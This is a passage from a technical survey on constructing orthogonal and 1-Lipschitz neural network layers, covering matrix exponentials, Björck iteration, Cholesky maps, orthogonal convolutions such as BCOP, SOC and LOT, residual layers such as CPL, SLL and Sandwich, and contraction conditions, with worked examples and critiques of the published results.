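The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

If A is skew-symmetric, W = exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In the plane, where A has off-diagonal entries a and −a, W rotates by a radians, so a half turn needs only a = π. Every rotation in n dimensions splits into rotations of separate planes, so the exponential can produce all of them. It can't produce a matrix with determinant −1, because the determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the sum of A's diagonal entries, which is e⁰ = 1. This matters little in training because orthogonal matrices with determinants 1 and −1 form two disconnected sets, and gradient descent could not move continuously from one to the other.

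Different matrices A can give the same W, since rotating by an angle a or by a + 2π gives the same result. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio prove that A is unique within a region around zero that covers almost all rotations. In their experiments, training that started in this region never left it.

Truncating the exponential series can break the Lipschitz bound. For a plane that should rotate by 3 radians, stopping after the sixth power gives a matrix that stretches vectors by a factor of 1.25. Lai and colleagues raise this objection to a convolutional layer that uses a truncated exponential. The standard remedy is to halve A until its norm is below ½, apply the approximation, and square the result once for each halving. Three halvings reduce 3 radians to 0.375, and the same six powers then give a stretch factor within one part in a million of 1.

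Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio combine this with Padé approximants, which are ratios of polynomials. The Cayley transform is the simplest of them. Approximants of this kind map a skew-symmetric matrix to an exactly orthogonal one, apart from rounding error, so a poor approximation of the exponential doesn't weaken the Lipschitz bound.

Boissin and colleagues instead divide A by its spectral norm and then truncate the series. This fixes the largest rotation angle at 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, so a single layer can't make a quarter turn.

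The exponential takes more computation than the Cayley transform, and its gradient requires the exponential of a 2n × 2n matrix. But W doesn't depend on the training examples, so the program computes the exponential and its gradient only once per batch. When a recurrent network with n = 512 hidden units reads a batch of 128 sequences of 784 steps, multiplying by W at every step takes about 196n³ operations in the forward pass alone, while the exponential takes only a few multiples of n³. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio noticed no slowdown at this width.

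They also compared the exponential with the Cayley version of Helfrich and colleagues. With 512 hidden units, the exponential scored 98.7% on pixel MNIST and the Cayley version 98.2%. On scrambled pixels, they scored 96.6% and 96.5%. The difference was clearer on the copying task with a wait of 2,000 steps. Only the exponential network learned the task fully, and the Cayley network trained unstably, probably because of the growing entries in A. The comparison between the two maps is more informative than the one with LSTMs, which look undertrained. An LSTM with 128 units reached only 81.9% on pixel MNIST here, compared with 97.3% in the experiments described earlier.

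### The polar factor and Björck's iteration

If M = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M, its polar factor is

W = UVᵀ = M(MᵀM)^(−1/2).

If a square matrix M has the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, its polar factor W = UVᵀ is orthogonal because U and V are. W is also the nearest orthogonal matrix to M in Frobenius norm. Every orthogonal matrix is its own polar factor, so the map from M to W can produce any orthogonal matrix, whether its determinant is 1 or −1. W is not unique if M has a zero singular value. If two singular values are tiny, a small change in M can rotate W by a large angle.

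Björck's iteration computes the polar factor without a decomposition. Write MᵀM as I − Q. The inverse square root then has the series I + Q/2 + 3Q²/8 + …, and keeping two terms gives the update

M ← M(I + Q/2) = (3M − MMᵀM)/2.

This is also the Newton–Schulz iteration. Like the orthogonality penalty's step with c = ½, it changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2:

| Starting value | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | 20 rounds |
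|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.0034 | 0.0051 | 0.058 | 0.42 | 0.9999 |

When s is near 1, each round reduces an error e to about 1.5e², so the last few rounds shrink the error quickly. When s is near 0, the s² term is negligible and each round only multiplies s by about 1.5. A value of 0.001 therefore needs about 15 rounds before the fast phase begins.

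The Lipschitz bound still holds if the iteration stops early. The function s(3 − s²)/2 never exceeds 1 for s between 0 and √3, so a single round brings every singular value in that range to at most 1. However, stopping early leaves some directions shrunk. Anil and colleagues use two or three rounds per forward pass during training and 15 or more at the end. In their measurements on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, one round took 0.02 seconds and ten took 0.21.

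To scale M down before the first round, Anil and colleagues suggest dividing it by an upper bound on the spectral norm that is quick to compute, such as √n times the largest sum of absolute values in a row. This bound can be much larger than the norm. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random normal numbers, the norm is about 63 and the bound about 27,000, so dividing by the bound makes every singular value over 400 times smaller than dividing by the norm would, which adds about 15 rounds. Dividing by a power-iteration estimate of the norm avoids these extra rounds.

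A related method, layer-wise orthogonal training, uses Newton's method to compute (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) and multiplies M by it. Forming MMᵀ squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, which magnifies rounding errors. Lai and colleagues found that the result was not orthogonal for badly conditioned matrices, even with 64-bit numbers. Starting training from a standard random matrix instead of the identity was enough to cause this failure.

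### The Cholesky map

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, propose a faster route. If M is invertible, there is exactly one lower triangular matrix L with positive diagonal entries such that MMᵀ = LLᵀ. This is the Cholesky decomposition, and the map is

W = L⁻¹M.

Then WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. If M is already orthogonal, L is the identity and W = M, so this map can also produce every orthogonal matrix. The program solves the triangular system LW = M row by row instead of inverting L. Hu and colleagues say the method is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform.

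This gives the same result as applying the Gram–Schmidt process to the rows of M. The first row keeps its direction, and each later row loses its components along the rows above it. W is therefore usually not the nearest orthogonal matrix to M. For M with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the Cholesky map gives the identity, at a Frobenius distance of 1 from M. The nearest orthogonal matrix is the polar factor, a rotation by about 27 degrees, at a distance of 0.73.

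Like Newton's method, the Cholesky map loses precision by forming MMᵀ. With 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits, the decomposition can fail once the largest singular value of M is a few thousand times the smallest. Boissin and colleagues guard against this by decomposing MMᵀ + εI for a small ε. W is then not exactly orthogonal, because a singular value s of M becomes s/√(s² + ε) in W, which is about 0.71 if s = √ε. All these values are below 1, so the Lipschitz bound still holds in exact arithmetic, and only directions with very small s shrink noticeably.

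Hu and colleagues apply the map to I + M instead of M. When M is small, the layer then starts near the identity, which they say makes training many stacked layers more effective.

### Training on the set of orthogonal matrices

All four maps are part of the network, so training has to differentiate through them. An optimiser on the *manifold* of orthogonal matrices, the curved surface these matrices form, avoids this by updating W directly.

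Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the current W. A small change T keeps W orthogonal, to first order, if WᵀT is skew-symmetric, meaning that WᵀT + TᵀW = 0. Such matrices T form the tangent space at W. To project G onto this space, we split WᵀG into a symmetric part S and a skew-symmetric part A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2, so that G = WS + WA. The term WS is perpendicular to the tangent space, so the projected gradient is WA.

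A straight step to W − ηWA, where η is the learning rate, still leaves the curved surface slightly. If W is the identity, A is a quarter turn and η = 0.1, every vector grows by a factor of √1.01. A thousand such steps would multiply lengths by about 145. The optimiser therefore follows the surface instead:

W ← W exp(−ηA).

The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so multiplying an orthogonal weight matrix W by an orthogonal update keeps it orthogonal. Brau and colleagues list two alternatives to computing this update with the matrix exponential. One uses the Cayley transform instead, and the other takes the orthogonal polar factor of W − ηG. The Cayley transform's main weakness is that it cannot produce 180-degree rotations, but this hardly matters here because each step needs only a small rotation.

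However, errors accumulate in a manifold optimiser because it stores W itself, so each step starts with the errors left by earlier ones. A parametrisation avoids this by recomputing W from its free parameters after every update.

*Trivializations for Gradient-Based Optimization on Manifolds* (2019) describes a method that has the two approaches as its extreme cases. For orthogonal matrices, it amounts to writing W = B exp(A) and training A while keeping the base matrix B fixed for K steps. The current W then becomes the new base, and A returns to zero. The method is gradient descent on the manifold if K = 1, and an ordinary parametrisation if the base never changes.

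### LipNeXt's training algorithm

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use manifold optimisation to train 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. Each update of an orthogonal matrix W goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and project it onto the tangent space.
2. Use Adam's running averages to turn the projected gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ.
3. Replace W by W exp(Δ), with a truncated series for the exponential.
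4. Every few steps, return to the W from the start of that interval and apply half of the total update since then.
5. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), compute the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and replace W by UVᵀ.

The paper's pseudocode omits the multiplication by Wᵀ that makes Δ skew-symmetric, but the formula in its text includes it. With this multiplication, Adam's scaling preserves the skew-symmetry, because it divides each entry by a number that depends on the average squared gradient, and these numbers form a symmetric matrix.

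The length of the series depends on the Frobenius norm of Δ. The last column follows from applying the truncated series to a rotation of a single plane:

| Norm of Δ | Highest power kept | Largest error in a singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Δ² | 0.0000002 too high |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Δ³ | 0.00004 too low |
| 0.25 to 1 | Δ⁴ | 0.0008 too low |
| 1 or more | Full exponential | Rounding only |

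Only the shortest series can push a singular value above 1, and a thousand such steps would raise it by at most 0.0002. Truncation therefore poses little risk to the Lipschitz bound, and the decomposition in step 5 removes both the truncation error and accumulated rounding errors. The decomposition is computed only once per epoch, which keeps the added computation manageable.

According to Hu and colleagues, the extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update, because large models train with small learning rates. But the norm of Δ also grows with width. If Adam changes every entry by about 0.001, Δ has a norm of about 2 for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, which requires the full exponential. The method therefore saves work only if typical updates are well below the learning rate.

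Step 4 adapts Lookahead, a technique that averages the current weights with those from several steps before. An ordinary average would break orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the matrices Δ since the earlier point, halves the sum and multiplies the earlier W by the exponential of the result, which gives a turn of 45 degrees in this example. The new matrix is orthogonal up to the truncation error because a sum of skew-symmetric matrices is skew-symmetric. When the updates are small, it is also close to the ordinary average.

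Both corrections helped a little. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy at a radius of 0.14 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the decomposition and to 72.4% without the averaging.

The optimiser handles only square matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels sideways, up or down.

### What standard libraries offer

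PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal* offers the matrix exponential, the Cayley transform and products of Householder reflections. By default, it uses the exponential for square or complex matrices and reflections for the rest. According to the documentation, weights often converge faster with the exponential or the Cayley transform than with reflections, but those two are slower to compute for very thin or very wide matrices.

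By default, PyTorch also stores a base matrix B, as in the trivialisation method. This takes some extra memory but lets training start from any given orthogonal matrix. If that matrix has determinant −1, the exponential reaches exactly the orthogonal matrices with determinant −1.

The PyTorch library Orthogonium offers the exponential, the Cayley transform, Björck's iteration, the Cholesky map and a version of Gram–Schmidt that corrects for rounding errors as it goes. The library can first divide the matrix by its spectral norm. Boissin and colleagues say that 12 to 25 rounds of Björck's iteration are then enough in practice.

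## Convolutional and residual layers with a built-in bound

The maps in the previous section can change any entry of a matrix to make it orthogonal. The full matrix of a convolutional layer repeats the kernel's few weights at every position in the image, so its entries can't change independently. Convolutions therefore need their own constructions.

### Why an orthogonal kernel matrix is not enough

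Take a one-dimensional image that wraps around, with a list of m numbers xᵢ at each pixel, and a kernel that covers two pixels. The kernel consists of two m × m matrices A and B, and the layer computes

yᵢ = Axᵢ + Bxᵢ₋₁.

The layer is orthogonal when AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I and ABᵀ = 0. The first equation makes the rows for one output pixel perpendicular to each other, with length 1. The second makes them perpendicular to the rows for the next output pixel, which share an input pixel with them. A semi-orthogonal kernel matrix [A B] satisfies the first equation, but ABᵀ can still be nonzero. The layer can then stretch some images, as the uniform 3 × 3 kernel did earlier. A k × k kernel can stretch them by up to a factor of k.

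Dividing the kernel by k restores a Lipschitz bound of 1. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* and found that many of the layer's singular values were close to 0 after training. The same happened when they divided each layer by its true norm.

### With one channel, only shifts preserve length

With only one channel, A and B are numbers a and b with a² + b² = 1 and ab = 0. One of them must be 0 and the other 1 or −1, so the layer can only shift the image by a pixel or leave it in place, possibly with its sign reversed.

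A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues state that when the image wraps around at its edges, this layer preserves all distances if and only if each k × k kernel, for any k, has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1.

For images whose sides are at least 2k − 1 pixels, there is a short proof that a k × k kernel that preserves lengths has only one nonzero weight. Such a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. Suppose it has at least two nonzero weights, and read them row by row, like text. Shift a copy so that its first nonzero weight lands on the original's last. No other nonzero weights overlap, so the inner product is the product of these two weights. This isn't zero, so the kernel isn't perpendicular to that copy. A kernel with a single nonzero weight preserves lengths only if that weight is 1 or −1.

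The published proof has a gap because it uses only two facts about the weights, that their squares sum to 1 and that they themselves sum to 1 or −1. The weights −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 satisfy both conditions, and a kernel with these weights in one row preserves all lengths on an image three pixels wide. So the theorem can fail when the kernel spans the image, but this matters only for very small images.

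LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Each block computes RᵀS(Rx), where R is an orthogonal matrix applied at every pixel and S shifts some channels by one pixel. By default, a sixteenth of the channels shift in each of the four directions. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy at a radius of 0.14 was 73.2% with this setting, 53.6% with no shifts and 67.4% when every channel shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel makes the network lose information about position.

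### BCOP: composing small orthogonal kernels

With several channels, ABᵀ can be zero even if neither matrix is. Let P be a symmetric projector, a matrix with P = Pᵀ = P², and set A = P and B = I − P. Then

AAᵀ + BBᵀ = P + (I − P) = I and ABᵀ = P − P² = 0.

This layer uses a projection P to split the channel values at each pixel into two perpendicular parts. It leaves the part P projects onto in place and moves the other to the next pixel. For example, if P projects onto the first of two channels, the layer shifts only the second. For a general P, it does the same in rotated channel coordinates, so it closely resembles LipNeXt's block.

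Li and colleagues' Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP) builds larger kernels from these pieces. Composing orthogonal convolutions gives an orthogonal convolution with a larger kernel. For a k × k kernel, BCOP starts with a channel-mixing orthogonal matrix and composes it with k − 1 vertical and k − 1 horizontal two-pixel pieces. A 3 × 3 kernel therefore needs five matrices. Multiplying the pieces out gives one ordinary kernel, which the program can store after training.

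Every orthogonal kernel in one dimension factors in this way, but in two dimensions Li and colleagues found orthogonal convolutions that BCOP can't produce. They left open whether a simple change to BCOP would let it produce them.

Gradient descent also can't change the rank of a projector. The rank is an integer equal to the sum of the diagonal entries, so it can't change when those entries vary continuously. For one-dimensional kernels of size K with n channels, the orthogonal convolutions form 2(K − 1)n + 2 disconnected sets, or 258 for K = 3 and n = 64. BCOP fixes every rank at half the number of channels. It computes each projector as P = QQᵀ, where Q is a tall matrix that Björck's iteration makes semi-orthogonal. Li and colleagues prove that doubling the number of channels lets this one rank reproduce all the others, though it requires four times as many parameters.

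In *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, Singla and Feizi (2021) object that errors in the projectors carry over to the kernel, with no guaranteed limit on their size. The Lipschitz bound still holds as long as Q has no singular value above 1, which Björck's iteration ensures after suitable scaling. The eigenvalues p of QQᵀ then lie between 0 and 1. At each frequency, the two-pixel layer multiplies the corresponding eigenvector by p + (1 − p)z, where z is a complex number of absolute value 1. This is a weighted average of 1 and z, so its absolute value can't exceed 1. Stopping the iteration early therefore shrinks some signals but doesn't amplify any.

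Li and colleagues also used their layers to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. This distance is a maximum over 1-Lipschitz functions, so every trained network gives a lower bound, and higher values are closer to the true distance. With an activation that sorts pairs of numbers, BCOP reached 9.91, compared with 8.95 for rescaled orthogonal kernel matrices and 7.39 for spectral normalisation.

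### Skew orthogonal convolution

Singla and Feizi construct orthogonal convolutions using the matrix exponential, which turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. Transposing a convolution's full matrix is equivalent to flipping the kernel horizontally and vertically and swapping its input and output channels. If these operations turn a kernel M into M′, then the kernel L = M − M′ has a skew-symmetric full matrix J. In one dimension with one channel, the kernel (a, b, c) becomes (a − c, 0, c − a).

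The layer, called skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), never forms exp(J). It applies L repeatedly and adds up

x + L⋆x + (L⋆L⋆x)/2 + (L⋆L⋆L⋆x)/6 + …,

where ⋆ stands for convolution. Singla and Feizi prove that stopping after t terms changes the layer's matrix by at most ‖J‖ᵗ/t! in spectral norm. To keep ‖J‖ small, they reshape the kernel into four different matrices, divide it by the smallest of their spectral norms and multiply by 0.7. For a 3 × 3 kernel, this guarantees that ‖J‖ is at most 2.1.

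The bound of 2.1 on ‖J‖ only has to control the truncation error. It would be useless as a Lipschitz bound for each layer, since it allows a factor of about 8 × 10¹² over 40 layers. With the 12 terms that Singla and Feizi use for evaluation, the error is at most 0.000015 per layer, and 40 layers have a product bound of 1.0006. The objection of Lai and colleagues to truncated exponentials therefore matters little with 12 terms. During training, SOC uses only 6 terms, for which the error bound is 0.12. The limit on ‖J‖ also keeps a layer's rotations to at most 2.1 radians, or about 120 degrees.

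SOC stays orthogonal with zero padding, although a single zero-padded convolution can be orthogonal only if it doesn't mix neighbouring pixels. That restriction doesn't apply to SOC because each application of L discards values shifted past the edge, so the whole series doesn't act as one fixed kernel near the border.

The drawback is that each layer needs 11 convolutions for every image. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) shows how to compute the exponential of the kernel once and store it. But the stored kernel is much larger, 23 × 23 for a 3 × 3 kernel and 12 terms, and according to the paper the gain is likely to be limited because software is optimised for small kernels. With zero padding, the large kernel also loses exact orthogonality near the border, though apart from truncation error it still can't increase a signal's norm.

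### Cayley and LOT: one matrix per frequency

The Fourier transform that gives the singular values of a wrap-around convolution can also be used to constrain them. Brau and colleagues note that the layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when the complex matrix at each frequency has spectral norm at most 1. With equal numbers of input and output channels, the layer is orthogonal exactly when each of these matrices is unitary. Any map that makes a dense matrix orthogonal can therefore make a convolution orthogonal when applied at each frequency.

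Trockman and Kolter do this with the Cayley transform in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021). For the matrix B at each frequency, they form the skew-Hermitian matrix B − B*, where B* is the conjugate transpose, and apply

(I − B + B*)(I + B − B*)⁻¹.

The result is a real convolution because a real kernel has complex conjugate matrices at opposite frequencies, and the Cayley transform preserves this relation.

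Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT), the Newton-based method from the previous section, uses the polar factor V(V*V)^(−1/2) at each frequency instead. It starts from Y = V*V and Z = I and repeats

Y ← ½Y(3I − ZY), Z ← ½(3I − ZY)Z,

where both updates use the old values. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, write that Y converges to the inverse square root, but it is Z that does, while Y converges to the square root. By their count of operations, LOT's usual 10 rounds take about 40 times as many multiplications as the Cayley transform.

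Both methods need much more memory for weights than a small kernel does. For a 32 × 32 image and 64 channels, a 3 × 3 kernel has 36,864 weights, while the frequency matrices have about 4.2 million entries, roughly half of them redundant because the matrices come in conjugate pairs. The orthogonal kernel generally covers the whole image, even if the free parameters form a 3 × 3 kernel. Programs therefore keep the matrices in frequency form and run a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, including after training.

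### AOL: rescaling by diagonal dominance

The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert divides column i of the weight matrix W by √dᵢ, where dᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. The rescaled matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 but need not be orthogonal, and computing it takes no iteration or matrix inversion.

To see why this works, consider the matrix diag(d) − G. Each of its diagonal entries equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. It is therefore diagonally dominant, and for every vector x

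Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ² − xᵀGx ≥ Σᵢ<ⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| (|xᵢ| − |xⱼ|)² ≥ 0.

Since xᵀGx = ‖Wx‖², this gives ‖Wx‖² ≤ Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ². Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/√dᵢ, and substitute x = Dz. The inequality becomes ‖WDz‖² ≤ ‖z‖², so WD has spectral norm at most 1.

Let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its row sums are 2 and 3. Dividing the columns by √2 and √3 gives

WD, with rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577).

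The eigenvalues of (WD)ᵀWD add up to 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 and multiply to 1/6, so they are 1 and 1/6. The singular values of WD are therefore 1 and about 0.41. Dividing W by its spectral norm, about 1.618, would instead give singular values of 1 and about 0.38.

If the columns of W are perpendicular, G is diagonal and AOL scales each column to length 1, which makes the matrix semi-orthogonal. Hu and colleagues report that AOL layers are nearly orthogonal after training. In a convolution, the entries of G are inner products between shifted copies of the kernel. The sums dᵢ depend only on the input channel, so AOL needs just one scaling factor per input channel. It also keeps the kernel small and works for any image size.

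### The convex potential layer

A residual layer adds a correction to its input, and bounding the two parts separately gives a Lipschitz bound above 1. The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues avoids this by using the same matrix W twice:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where the activation σ has slopes between 0 and 1, as ReLU does. Its Jacobian is

J = I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀSW,

where S is the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. For any vector x, the number xᵀWᵀSWx is at least 0 and at most ‖Wx‖². The symmetric matrix WᵀSW therefore has all its eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², and those of J lie between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1. Because J is symmetric, its spectral norm is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which is at most 1.

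ReLU has no slope at 0, so the proof needs a small change. For any two inputs x and y, f(x) − f(y) equals a matrix of the same form times x − y, but the entries of S are now the average slopes between the two points, which also lie between 0 and 1.

With a single row wᵀ and ReLU, the layer leaves every point on one side of the plane wᵀx + b = 0 unchanged and reflects every point on the other side across the plane. The reflection is a Householder reflection, apart from the shift due to b.

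The formula requires the true norm of W, which power iteration approaches from below. If the estimate is 1% too low, J can have an eigenvalue of −1.04, so the bound is reliable only once the iteration has converged closely.

Bounding the parts separately would give a much worse bound of 3, because the identity contributes 1 and the correction contributes (2/‖W‖²) × ‖W‖ × ‖W‖ = 2. This is the best possible bound if we know only that the activation's slopes lie between −1 and 1, since σ(t) = −t would triple the input along W's top singular direction. The proof of a bound of 1 also requires that the activation never decreases, which makes the correction oppose the input difference instead of adding to it.

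### SLL: a condition on weights and activation together

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) generalises this argument. (SDP stands for semidefinite programming.) *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) defines it as

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b),

where T is diagonal with positive entries. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite, meaning that ‖Wz‖² ≤ zᵀTz for every vector z.

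For two inputs that differ by δ, let v = Wᵀδ be the difference just before the activation and s the difference just after it. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, each sᵢ has the same sign as vᵢ and is no larger, so sᵢ² ≤ sᵢvᵢ. The squared length of the output difference is then

‖δ‖² − 4vᵀT⁻¹s + 4‖WT⁻¹s‖² ≤ ‖δ‖² − 4vᵀT⁻¹s + 4sᵀT⁻¹s = ‖δ‖² − 4 Σᵢ sᵢ(vᵢ − sᵢ)/Tᵢ ≤ ‖δ‖².

Choosing T = ‖W‖²I gives the convex potential layer, with W and Wᵀ exchanged. Using AOL's row sums for T also works, by the diagonal dominance argument. SLL adds a trainable positive number qᵢ for each hidden unit and sets

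Tᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ.

Multiplying row i and column i of T − WᵀW by qᵢ, for every i, makes the matrix diagonally dominant, so the condition holds for any positive q. Smaller entries in T allow a larger correction, and training can adjust q to shrink some entries, though this enlarges others.

### The Sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester start from a semidefinite condition on a whole feedforward network, due to Fazlyab and colleagues. For a network W₁σ(W₀x + b) with one hidden layer and a Lipschitz bound of 1, it requires a positive diagonal matrix Λ such that

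2Λ − ΛW₀W₀ᵀΛ − W₁ᵀW₁ is positive semidefinite.

With δ and s as before, v = W₀δ and g = W₀ᵀΛs, this implies

‖W₁s‖² ≤ 2sᵀΛs − ‖g‖² ≤ 2sᵀΛv − ‖g‖² = 2gᵀδ − ‖g‖² = ‖δ‖² − ‖δ − g‖² ≤ ‖δ‖².

If W₀ and W₁ both have norm at most 1, then Λ = I meets the semidefinite condition, so the condition admits every network that separate norm bounds admit. It also admits others. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) limits x to the interval from 0 to 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1. Its weights are W₀ = (1, 1)ᵀ and W₁ = (1, −1), each with norm √2, so the product bound is 2, and rescaling the hidden units can't lower it. The semidefinite condition still holds with Λ = I, because W₀W₀ᵀ + W₁ᵀW₁ = 2I. The first layer stretches its input most in the direction (1, 1), which the output layer maps to zero.

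To build such networks without solving an optimisation problem, Wang and Manchester choose matrices A and B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I and a positive diagonal matrix Ψ. Their Sandwich layer is

h(x) = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Setting Λ = Ψ² turns the expression in the condition into 2Ψ(I − BBᵀ − AAᵀ)Ψ, which is zero, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. A Cayley transform for rectangular matrices supplies A and B. From free matrices X and Y, it forms Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY and sets

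Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z) and Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

When Sandwich layers are stacked, the Aᵀ of one layer and the B of the next merge into a single weight matrix. The result is an ordinary feedforward network whose neighbouring weight matrices share parameters. Wang and Manchester prove that a feedforward network satisfies Fazlyab and colleagues' condition if and only if its weights can take this form. The condition is only sufficient, so some 1-Lipschitz networks don't satisfy it. Fazlyab and colleagues had claimed that non-diagonal matrices Λ give tighter bounds, but Wang and Manchester point out that a later paper gave a counterexample.

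For convolutions, the Sandwich layer applies the Cayley transform at each frequency. The activation works on pixels, so the layer has to leave the frequency domain to apply it and then return.

### Signal decay at initialisation

A layer with a bound of 1 can still shrink its input far more than necessary. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) studied this in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, using deep ReLU networks with AOL's rescaling and independent random starting weights. Starting with larger weights, the usual remedy for a signal that shrinks from layer to layer, has no effect here because multiplying W by a constant leaves the rescaled matrix unchanged.

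For a layer with n inputs and d outputs, they find that the rescaled weights have a variance of

1/(d + (n − 1)c), where c ≈ √(2d/π) for large d.

Without biases, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by r, which is n/2 times the variance of the weights, with the factor ½ coming from ReLU. For n = d = 2,048, r is about 0.013, so the signal's variance falls to less than a billionth of its original value after five layers. Juston and colleagues give ½ as the limit of r in the most favourable case, a single output and many inputs. Their own formula gives π/4, or about 0.79, which is still below 1, so their conclusion that the signal always decays still holds. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization* (2026) describes the resulting loss of information between layers as extremely fast.

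Random biases with variance 1 − r bring the variance of the forward signal back to about 1, but the gradients still shrink by a similar factor in every layer during backpropagation. The part of the output that distinguishes one image from another also still shrinks, because the biases are the same for every input.

The result assumes independent random weights. If W instead starts as an orthogonal matrix, AOL's rescaling leaves it unchanged, and only ReLU shrinks the signal, halving the variance at each layer. The analysis also covers only plain layers, although Juston and colleagues present it as a result about SLL too. A residual SLL layer passes its input on directly, so a large T only makes the correction small. With a random 2,048 × 2,048 matrix W and all qᵢ equal, the eigenvalues of the layer's Jacobian start between about 0.78 and 1, so the layer keeps most of the signal.

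## Bounding eigenvalues, and when that makes a network contractive

A bound on each layer limits how much a network can stretch a difference between two inputs. Recurrent networks and models of physical systems also feed their own state back in at every step, so it also matters whether two runs that start in different states but receive the same inputs converge to each other. In a linear system x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, the inputs cancel in the difference between two such runs, which follows Δ_{t+1} = AΔ_t. All runs therefore converge to each other exactly when the spectral radius of A (the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues) is below 1, as Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021) explain in the tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*. This result has led researchers to constrain eigenvalues in nonlinear networks too, although the same argument doesn't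 hold there.

### Perron–Frobenius weights

The Perron–Frobenius theorem concerns square matrices with positive entries. Such a matrix has a positive eigenvalue that is larger than the absolute value of any other, and it lies between the smallest and the largest row sum. Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2022), in *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems*, and Skomski and colleagues use this to build a weight matrix W from two free matrices A′ and M′:

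Mᵢⱼ = λ_max − (λ_max − λ_min)·sigmoid(M′ᵢⱼ), Wᵢⱼ = softmax(A′ᵢ)ⱼ · Mᵢⱼ.

The softmax runs along each row of A′, so each row of its output has positive entries that add up to 1. Each row sum of W is then a weighted average of entries of M, all of which lie between λ_min and λ_max. If λ_min is positive, W is a positive matrix and its dominant eigenvalue lies in the same interval. With λ_max = 0.9, the spectral radius is at most 0.9 for any values of the free parameters.

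Keeping the sum of absolute values in each row of W at or below 0.9 doesn't bound the spectral norm by 0.9. Let both rows of W be (0.88, 0.02). The row sums are 0.9 and the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0, but W sends (1, 0) to (0.88, 0.88), which has length 1.245. The vector becomes shorter than its original length only after the fourth multiplication by W. With n states, the spectral norm can come close to 0.9√n, which is 9 for n = 100.

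The row sums do limit another measure of distance, the largest absolute difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm). If no coordinate of d exceeds m in absolute value, and the absolute values in each row of W add up to at most c, then

|Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|·m ≤ cm.

A network is therefore contractive in the maximum norm, and Banach's theorem applies, if its activations have slopes between −1 and 1 and every layer's absolute row sums are at most c < 1. For a single recurrent layer, the Euclidean distance between two runs after t steps is at most √n·cᵗ times its initial value. With n = 100 and c = 0.9, the distance may grow at first, but after 22 steps it must be smaller than its initial value.

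Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues require every weight matrix to have a *spectral* norm below 1 and list the Perron–Frobenius formula among the ways to achieve this, but the example above shows that the formula does not guarantee it. *On the Stochastic Stability of Deep Markov Models* (Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem by stating the condition for general p-norms, which include the maximum norm.

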